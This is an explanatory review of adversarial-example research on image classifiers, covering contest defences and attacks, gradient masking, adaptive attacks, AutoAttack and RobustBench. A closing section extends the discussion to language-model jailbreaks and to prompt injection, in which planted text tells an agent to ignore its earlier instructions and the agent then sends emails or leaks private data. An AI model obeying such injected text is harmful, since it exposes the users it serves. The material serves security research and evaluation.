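The new network's error rate was only about 7 percentage points higher under attack than on clean images. It was still vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for black-box attacks, but it applies only if future attacks are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

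### How much did the attackers know?

In the first practice round, this network came first of 70 defences, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the next best. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so attackers could compute its gradients. In the final it scored 77.3% on average and 1.9% in the worst case. The attacks had improved in other ways by then, but a worst case of 1.9% is what one would expect from a white-box attack on a network that does not resist iterative attacks.

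Most of the top defences in the final were built on the published network. Attackers didn't know the complete defences, but many had that network's weights, so the contest was less of a black-box test than you would expect from its rules.

The best worst-case score went to Moraes, who, according to Tramèr and colleagues, took the published network and randomly perturbed each image before classifying it. That raised the worst-case score from 1.9% to 53.6%, with no further training mentioned. The strongest attacks were probably fitted closely to the published network and lost much of their effect when the input changed slightly. Some of the 53.6% may therefore reflect the attackers' ignorance of the random step, which they could otherwise have prepared for.

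The fourth-placed defence worked in a similar way. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 block and passed the result to several published, adversarially trained networks. In one of his tests at ε = 16, an attack on a large set of networks made the defence's networks misclassify 99.4% of unfiltered images and 43.1% of filtered ones. On an ordinary Inception v4 the filter helped much less, reducing the error rate from 62.5% to 57.5%. He suspected that the filter was not really removing the perturbation. He computed the attacks without the filter, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who included it.

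### The momentum attack

TSAIL's attack, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, is designed to transfer better than BIM. BIM follows one network's gradient so closely that its perturbations often fail on other networks. The momentum attack keeps a running total of the gradients and follows that:

g_(t+1) = μ·g_t + ∇J(X_t, y) ÷ ‖∇J(X_t, y)‖₁

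X_(t+1) = X_t + α·sign(g_(t+1))

Here g_t is the running total after t steps, starting at zero, and μ sets how much of it the attack keeps at each step. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, stops an unusually large one from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, or 1.6 for ten steps at ε = 16. Dong and colleagues found that μ = 1, which keeps the whole total, worked best.

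Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, −1 and +2. BIM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. The running totals are all positive (3, 2, 1 and 3), so the momentum attack moves the pixel up four times.

Dong and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 images with Inception v3 at ε = 16 and tested them on other networks. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified:

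| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Contest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Their main explanation is that a steadier direction moves the image past small quirks in one network's loss that other networks don't share. They also mention that momentum makes the total perturbation larger, because more pixel values keep changing in the same direction and end up near the limit. Both effects may contribute, and these results don't separate them.

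#### Pooling several networks

Momentum alone hardly affected the contest baseline, so TSAIL attacked several networks at once. They averaged the networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities:

l(X) = w₁·l₁(X) + w₂·l₂(X) + … + w_K·l_K(X)

The weights w add up to 1, and the attacker computes the usual loss from the pooled logits. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are the same as in the formula Elsayed and colleagues used for the ten networks in their experiment on people.

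In one test, Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together and tried the images on Inception v3, which they had left out of the attack. Pooling the logits fooled it on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging the probabilities and 81.9% for averaging the losses. When they left out one of three networks with ensemble adversarial training and attacked six others, the success rate on that network was 23.3% to 40.3%, so these networks were much harder to fool than ordinary ones but still vulnerable to transferred attacks.

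The winning non-targeted entry took ten steps against a group of eight networks. Four had adversarial training, including the contest baseline. Huang's attack also used a group of networks, but averaged the gradient over small random distortions of each image, much as Athalye's team had done for the turtle. To save time, he dropped undefended networks from the later steps, because the attack had usually fooled them after three or four steps.

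The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, trained a network to turn a clean image directly into an adversarial one, rather than altering it step by step. The network took 76 seconds per batch, compared with more than 400 for TSAIL and Huang. Its images often had jigsaw-like patterns, and classifiers tended to label them "jigsaw puzzle".

#### Why the targeted scores were lower

Several teams found that the targeted attacks they made on one network almost never worked on another. Yao Zhao and colleagues, who came third in the targeted track, report success rates close to zero in such tests. TSAIL saw no transfer either, so they attacked the public networks that defenders were likely to use.

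TSAIL's score of 40.2% therefore probably reflects how many defenders used public networks more than how well targeted attacks transfer. Huang also tried his random distortions in this track, but they severely reduced the success rate even on networks he had attacked directly. The distorted images usually still caused an error, but not the intended one.

### A denoiser trained on the classifier's own features

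TSAIL's defence cleans each image with a second neural network before classifying it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained such a network in the obvious way, by making the cleaned image x̂ match the original x pixel by pixel:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

This removed much of the noise, but the classifier still made many mistakes. The noise that was left grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and by the last layers it was nearly as disruptive as the full perturbation. Liao and colleagues therefore compared what the classifier computes from the two images:

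loss = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here f gives the classifier's values at a late layer, either its last set of image features or its logits. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the denoiser is trained. The loss is small when these values are close for the cleaned image and the original, even if the pixels differ.

The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 on clean images and on adversarial images made with Inception v4 at ε = 16:

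| Defence | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The logit-trained denoiser's output images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it was given. It had learned to cancel part of the perturbation and add changes that help the classifier. It still worked with a classifier it wasn't trained with. A version trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy on the same kind of attack from 48.6% to 72.7%, close to the 74.6% of a version trained for that ResNet.

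For the contest, TSAIL trained a feature-based denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' logits. None of the team's published tests covers an attacker who knows about the denoiser. Their paper reports "white-box" results, but according to a footnote, those attacks ignored the defence.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-placed defence randomly changes the size and position of each image. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) test a version that resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then adds black borders of random thickness to make it 331 pixels wide. An image r pixels wide fits into that frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of width and position in total.

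The random layers worked best against iterative attacks whose author didn't know about them. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an ordinary Inception v3 classified none of the images correctly, but adding the random layers raised its accuracy to 96.9%. Under the fast method at ε = 10, they raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%, since that method's cruder pattern survives resizing better, as it had survived printing. The tests used 5,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly when clean.

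Xie and colleagues therefore combined the random layers with the published network, which already resisted one-step attacks. For the contest, they averaged the network's predictions over 30 randomised versions of each image, about half of them mirrored. This raised the network's average score from 77.3% to 92.4% and its worst-case score from 1.9% to 25.2%, without further training.

They argued that an attacker could not account for all 12,528 patterns, but Wiyatno and colleagues note that Athalye and others disputed this. An attacker can average the gradient over a random sample of the patterns, as in Expectation over Transformation.

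### The 2018 contest and its rules on queries

The organisers of the next contest thought that the ban on queries had made defence too easy. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for a contest at NIPS 2018, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue that generic images are much easier to resist than attacks made for a particular model. The team came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL in Lausanne, and included Kurakin and Papernot.

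| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the defence | None | Up to 1,000 per image, showing only the chosen label |
| Limit on the perturbation | ε of 4 to 16 | None, but smaller changes score better |
| A defence's score | Average accuracy over all attacks | Median size of the smallest successful perturbation |
| Defences that answer at random | Allowed | Banned |

Under the new score, a defence could no longer make up for doing badly against one strong attack by doing well against many weak ones. For each image, the organisers would take the smallest perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found, and then take the median over all images. Suppose one attack needs perturbations of size 4, 9 and 6 to fool a model on three images, and another needs 7, 3 and 8. The smallest for each image are 4, 3 and 6, so the model scores the median, 4.

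The ban on random answers would have excluded the random resizing defence in its 2017 form. The rules also required finalists to publish their code. To keep the computation manageable, the contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images only 64 pixels wide.

The proposal also claims that the 2017 contest showed that ensemble adversarial training was an effective defence against transferred attacks. The first practice round supports this, but the final is weaker evidence because attackers by then had the network's weights. Dong and colleagues' success rates of 23% to 40% on networks they had left out suggest the protection was only partial.

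After the 2017 contest, its 1,000 development images became a common test set for research on transfer, often under the name "ImageNet-compatible dataset". They suit this use because networks classify nearly all the clean versions correctly, so most errors on the altered versions are due to the attack. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how a classifier performs on harder photographs.

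## Did the robustness claims of that period hold up under stronger attacks?

Most of the period's robustness claims did not hold up under stronger attacks. In their 2018 report on CleverHans, Papernot and colleagues assured researchers that high accuracy on a benchmark run with the library corresponds to a robust model. By then, other researchers had shown that several defences that scored well under standard attacks failed against attackers who took account of how they worked. These included the methods behind the top two defences in the NIPS contest. Training on strong, many-step attacks held up much better, and the highest-ranked classifiers of 2026 still rely on it.

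### A staircase with the same edge

Gradient masking can make a weak classifier look strong. Suppose a classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1 as its score and answers "cat" if the score is at least 0.5. The input is 0.56, and an attack can change it by at most ε = 0.1. The score has a slope of 1 with respect to the input, so the fast method lowers the input to 0.46 and the answer changes.

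Now the developer adds a step that rounds every input down to the nearest tenth. A graph of the score becomes a staircase, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps:

| Input | Score, no rounding | Slope | Score, with rounding | Slope | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Cat |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Cat |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | Not cat |

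The sign of zero is zero, so the fast method and BIM leave the input at 0.56, and the defence looks perfect when tested with either attack. But the boundary is still at 0.5, and every input gets the same answer as before. An attacker can cross the boundary by trying a few values at random, or by attacking the version without rounding and reusing the resulting input. They can also keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the slope.

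### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the defences in nine papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All nine papers claimed some robustness against white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design masks the gradient. They report breaking six of the seven completely and one partly.

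The researchers used a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient. If a defence had steps like the staircase, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally to get the classifier's answer but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as in the attack that produced the turtle. If the defence processed the image repeatedly, which makes the gradient vanish or explode, they either used BPDA or searched only among images that the processing leaves unchanged.

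| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean pieces | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

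The tests limited ε to about 8, except for the input transformations, where the researchers limited the root-mean-square change. The word "completely" slightly overstates the result, since PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy. The paper also counts as a defence a method for detecting adversarial examples, though its inventors had not proposed it as one.

Thermometer encoding, which Ian Goodfellow helped invent, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that changes only in steps. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. The original tests already showed a sign of gradient masking, because the adversarially trained network with this encoding kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same sign in an adversarially trained Inception v3.

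Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of masking. One-step attacks may succeed more often than many-step ones, random guessing may find errors that gradient attacks miss, or a larger ε may not raise the attack's success rate. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture, so the attack is faulty if it doesn't. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to distrust the score, although passing them all doesn't prove that the gradient is useful.

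#### Random resizing and padding

The inventors of random resizing had tried an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to zero. Every image received the attacker's chosen label in ten out of ten random trials, which was their requirement for counting an attack as successful.

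The 12,528 possible patterns gave little protection, because the accuracy of an estimated average depends on the number of draws, not the number of possible patterns. Ten draws per step were enough against another random defence in the study.

The test used an ordinary network with the random layers added. The contest entry added them to the published baseline network instead. That network was itself vulnerable to many-step white-box attacks, so the entry would probably have failed too.

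#### The defences that survived

The attacks did not disprove the claims of the other two papers, both of which used forms of adversarial training. The stronger method, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(X + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst perturbation δ of each training image, using PGD (BIM with a random start). The outer part trains the network to classify the result correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this network's accuracy to 47%, which was consistent with its inventors' claim. The other surviving defence kept 15% accuracy at an ε of about 4, close to the 16% its inventors had reported under a strong attack.

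### The winning denoiser at zero

The contest's winning defence, a denoiser, failed against ordinary PGD. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) took the published denoiser with its trained weights and ran PGD through it and the classifier together. At ε = 4, the smallest limit in the contest, accuracy was 0% and every targeted attack succeeded.

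Athalye and Carlini needed no special technique because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients. Liao and colleagues had left the denoiser out when they computed their own attacks. Athalye and Carlini call such attacks "oblivious" and argue that resisting them has little practical value, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know the type of defence and lack only the exact weights.

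The result is consistent with the contest score of 95.3%. If pixel values are whole numbers, ε = 4 allows nine choices for each of the 268,203 values in an image, or about 9^268,203 altered versions. The contest tried at most 145 altered versions of each image, made by programs whose authors had not seen the denoiser, and measured how often those versions fooled it. Athalye and Carlini searched for any version within the limit that would fool it, and found one for every image they tested. The contest score still helps predict how the denoiser would perform against similar attackers who don't know about it and can't query it.

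### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to test it with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about the defence and obeying only the stated limits, such as ε. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again, because the new version may resist only the previous attack.

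They also recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image. The contest's worst-case score chose one attack for the entire set, which favours the defence. Suppose that, in a set of four images, attack A fools a classifier on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on images 3 and 4. The classifier scores 50% against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

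In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines and a checklist for evaluating defences. Much of the basic advice was already in the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. Defenders should say exactly what the attacker knows and may change, make a claim specific enough to test (for example, 90% accuracy at a stated ε), release the code and the trained model, and try to break their own defence. Readers can then see what the defenders tested and repeat it.

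Guidelines can prevent known mistakes, but they cannot guarantee that someone has found the strongest attack. In 2020, Tramèr and other researchers found that many recent defences could be broken even though their inventors had tried adaptive attacks. Although a successful attack proves that a defence is weak, a failed one may only show that the attacker lacked time or skill. Inventors also have little reason to want attacks on their own defences to succeed.

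### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to give every defence the same reasonably strong test without anyone having to choose settings. It combines four attacks:

- APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, with the usual loss.
- A targeted version of APGD with a different loss, which still works when a network's very confident answers make the usual gradient vanish.
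- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary.
- Square, which changes random squares of the image and uses only the classifier's scores, so a flat slope doesn't stop it.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier resists all four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows the effect of this rule on a face classifier trained to protect the privacy of its training data. At an ε of about 8, the classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each form of APGD. The combined score was zero because the classifier got every image wrong under at least one attack.

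*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's first large test covered more than 50 defended models and found that most of the published scores were over 10 percentage points too high. A low AutoAttack score proves that a model is weak, because the attack has found actual errors, while a high score shows only that four known attacks failed.

### RobustBench and the best current scores

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone finds one. To enter, a classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, and it must not behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each image. These rules make AutoAttack's scores more reliable, but they exclude defences such as the staircase and random resizing, so the ranking does not measure how robust those are.

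In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% at ε = 8, so an attacker could still lower its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. It dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Madry's network from 2018 is at 44.04%, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points since then. Some other published defences did far worse, including one that classifies 91.03% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

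In May 2026, the best ImageNet score in the table included with Croce and colleagues' software package was 59.68% at ε = 4, with 78.62% on clean images. This is a great improvement on 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on many-step attacks. But the NIPS contest allowed an ε of up to 16, and the score would be lower at 16.

Better classifiers than these may exist. *VanillaBench* (2026) found 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench, none published after 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, but the May 2026 table does not include it.

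A high rank is also weak evidence of how a model will handle other kinds of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. Three adversarially trained networks got only 22.0% to 38.8% right, although such training helps on average across different kinds of image damage. *Auto-ART* describes another benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

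For one network in the CIFAR-10 table, the developers proved that no attack within the limit can push accuracy below 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so on this network it is nearly as strong as any attack within the limit can be. But the network sacrifices a lot of ordinary accuracy for this guarantee, classifying only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### When AutoAttack is not enough

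RobustBench itself contains defences whose scores fell after a more specific attack:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse would have ranked first on its AutoAttack score alone, but a version of APGD that used BPDA reduced its robust accuracy below that of the network it was meant to improve. Adversarial images made on a related network were enough to break the neural ODE's defense.

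In a newer case, AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of defences that add "dummy" classes to a classifier. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that AutoAttack searches for any answer other than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. The defence is built so that this answer does no harm. An adapted attack has to avoid the dummy classes as well as the correct one.

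*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives figures for AAA-sine, a defence that alters the scores a model returns so that an attacker who can only query the model moves in the wrong direction. Its inventors claimed that it would also resist adaptive attacks. At any point, however, the altered scores can mislead an attacker who tries to lower the loss or one who tries to raise it, but not both. An attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress reduced the model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

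Finding such a weakness usually takes an expert a lot of time, which is one reason adaptive attacks never became a standard test. Language models may reduce the expert time needed. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to break published defences by themselves. On the ten defences where they did best, all from a collection of self-study exercises, at least one model reduced accuracy to below 1%. On another defence, Robust ECOC, the best attack only reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%. These models date from early 2025, so current ones can probably do better.

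## Which real dangers was this research meant to address?

The researchers worried that attackers could fool classifiers already in use and, in the longer run, take control of much more capable AI systems. In 2018 some Brain researchers objected that few real attackers need changes too small to notice, so most published defences addressed no identifiable threat. Others replied that a reliable model should withstand such changes anyway. Brain then proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an input, but it seems never to have started.

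### Spam today, powerful AIs later

In their report on the NIPS contest, Kurakin and colleagues give the everyday example of someone altering a spam image to get it past a social network's filter. Looking much further ahead, they write that weaknesses similar to adversarial examples "could be used to compromise and control highly powerful AIs", and they therefore count robustness as an important part of AI safety. They don't describe how such a takeover would work, and the contest tested only image classifiers.

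Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended two grants for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". One was $265,000 for Cihang Xie, whose random resizing defence had come second in the contest, and the other was $330,000 for Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the stop-sign stickers.

There would be less need for such research if more capable models became robust without special effort. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability, found that more capable models also did better on older tests with manipulated text and on naturally difficult photographs. But general ability did not predict resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, or to gradient-based attacks on language models.

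In the patch paper, Brown and colleagues considered attackers of their own time. Many models run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may not need to hide the sticker. Someone who does notice it may take it for art. And if a developer has trained a model to resist small changes, the attacker has a good reason to make a large one.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took this argument much further. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, among them Goodfellow, and Justin Gilmer had also worked on the patch. They classified attackers by what each is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of every kind:

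| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds normal | A banned person in disguise passing both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam, or a malicious program that must still run |
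| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching the pirated match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. An attacker may still benefit from a subtle change, because it takes longer to discover and is easier to deny, but will use a visible one if an invisible one isn't possible.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a limit such as ε. These rules come closest to the first row of the table, which has no example. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by far more than ε.

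Their best-known example is the stop sign. Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Designing subtle stickers takes expertise, and the pattern may not fool the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers already have to plan for missing signs.

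The argument that an attacker could just knock down a stop sign is strongest if the attacker only wants the sign to disappear. Stickers can also make a classifier report a speed limit, and human drivers still see a stop sign, so people may not hurry to repair it. A fallen sign endangers everyone and is much more likely to attract a repair crew. Still, nearly every attack failed in later tests on four commercial cars, which suggests that stickers were less dependable than knocking the sign down.

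Gilmer and colleagues make the same comparison for other popular examples. An adversarial licence plate might confuse a traffic camera's software, but a person may still review the photo. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photo would stop both the software and the reviewer from reading it. At a guarded entrance, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the printed glasses of Sharif's team, because the disguise could also fool the guard.

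Other researchers shared this doubt. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that almost no papers compared the economics of adversarial examples with those of other attacks, and considered most of the security claims invalid for that reason. *Ares* (2022) cites a study in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to deal with them, and quotes a comment that the subject "looks futuristic".

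### Attacks without a perturbation

An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench in April 2026 misclassified 6.32% of clean images, so this attack would succeed about once in 16 tries. Many defences make the attack easier because they lower accuracy on clean images. People with no apparent expertise fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog, with tricks such as dressing a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

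Gilmer's team also attacked Madry's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. They left the pen strokes and their immediate surroundings alone and changed the background as much as they liked. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no access to the network's weights. Raising the limit enough to cover the background attack would not help, because it would then also include pictures of other digits.

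Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. They thought that a classifier with more errors among all possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For each photo, the fast method produces just one image out of an astronomical number of possible ones, but that image very often fools an undefended network. He wanted developers to estimate how often they would face an attacker:

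expected accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

In one comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. That threshold assumes a particular ten-step attack with a fixed limit. A stronger attack would probably raise the threshold, because the defended network would lose more of its advantage.

### The case for testing small changes

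Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Kurakin and Papernot, gave the best reply in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They concede that limiting attacks to small changes does not match real threats well and that few people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash. But they argue that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

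An attacker who is allowed to make any change that preserves an image's content is also allowed to make a tiny one. A classifier that fails when tested with small changes therefore fails against this attacker too, provided the attacker knows as much about the model as the tester did. The inference is weaker for an attacker who has to print the image or can't see the model's weights.

Small changes also make the test precise. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if the change is small enough, so software can count the errors without people labeling every image. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), by another team, likewise treats small-change tests as a simpler substitute for the guarantees that high-stakes systems will need.

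The test matters even if no attacker appears, because accidents can trigger rare errors. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it. Gilmer and colleagues describe supporting evidence from earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an attacker reliably found errors even when the model misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

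This is a good reason to use the test, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. Madry's network passed and still failed when the background changed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions had not carried over.

### A bird, a bicycle and no confident mistakes

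Two months after the critique, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without ε. The classifier would answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and weights and could submit any picture that at least three human judges unanimously recognised as a bird or a bicycle. The judges would accept only a real bird or bicycle, fully visible and filling at least half the picture. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

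The task was deliberately easy. People can reliably tell a bird from a bicycle, and ordinary classifiers could already do so perfectly on clean test images. The judges also decided whether an altered image still showed the original object, a question that had complicated the experiments on human vision.

Abstaining is useful. For example, a home assistant that is unsure which contact it heard can ask before it sends a private message. To exclude classifiers that always abstain, the organisers required good results on a secret set of clean images, but they asked for 80% accuracy in one place and perfect accuracy on 80% of the images in another. A classifier that answers all 1,000 images and gets 200 wrong meets the first rule but fails the second, which is stricter.

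Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the images, and another was SPSA, which CleverHans also includes. The third, the boundary attack, moved along the border between the classes, using only the classifier's decisions. The project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, gives these accuracies for classifiers that could abstain on 20% of the images:

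| Classifier | Clean | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had shown that a developer could stop both SPSA and the boundary attack by adding random noise to the input and rounding the output to 0 or 1, which is gradient masking. They expected adaptive attackers in the full contest to expose such tricks.

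In April 2020 the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, but there is no sign that they launched it. The code, now under Open Philanthropy's account, last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* still listed that date in December 2025. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* confirms that the NIPS 2018 contest, which rewarded small perturbations and needed no human judges, did finish.

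### What researchers kept for language models

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had exposed weaknesses in many image defences, compare a decade of work on images with current work on language models. The team still regards resistance to small changes as necessary for a robust image classifier, though not sufficient. They also still want defenders to test against attacks adapted to their defences, and note that the first tests of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness. They are sceptical of some developers' current attempts to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal signals, partly because similar detectors for adversarial images failed against newer attacks.

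They don't think ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an input, carries over to jailbreaks. An image attack needs this limit because if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. With a jailbreak, the harm lies in the output. A model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt, so researchers have no natural reason to limit how far the prompt may differ from an original.

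Attackers also have to search differently for text than for images. Against image classifiers, automated attacks that follow the gradient were better than people at finding the worst cases. Text changes in separate steps, which makes gradients less useful, and Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which human attackers still did better than automated methods. It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

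Prompt injection is the closest thing to the takeover that Kurakin's team feared. An attacker puts instructions into material that an AI agent will read, and the agent may then send emails or disclose private information. Rando and colleagues report that most such attacks use handwritten instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The attacker gains some control over the system without computing a perturbation.

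Rando and colleagues want researchers to return to some of the toy problems that Gilmer's team had complained about. They argue that researchers who can't solve a precise problem have little hope of solving a vague one, and mention jailbreaks confined to a fixed-length prefix as a possible example of a precise problem. Like Gilmer's team, they ask researchers to say whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding. They also acknowledge the opposing view that the work looks harder because researchers have finally turned to real security problems.

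The paper's full title says that this research "Is Not Making Any Progress" on language models, which overstates the paper's argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they argue that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models can still produce harmful output under attack.
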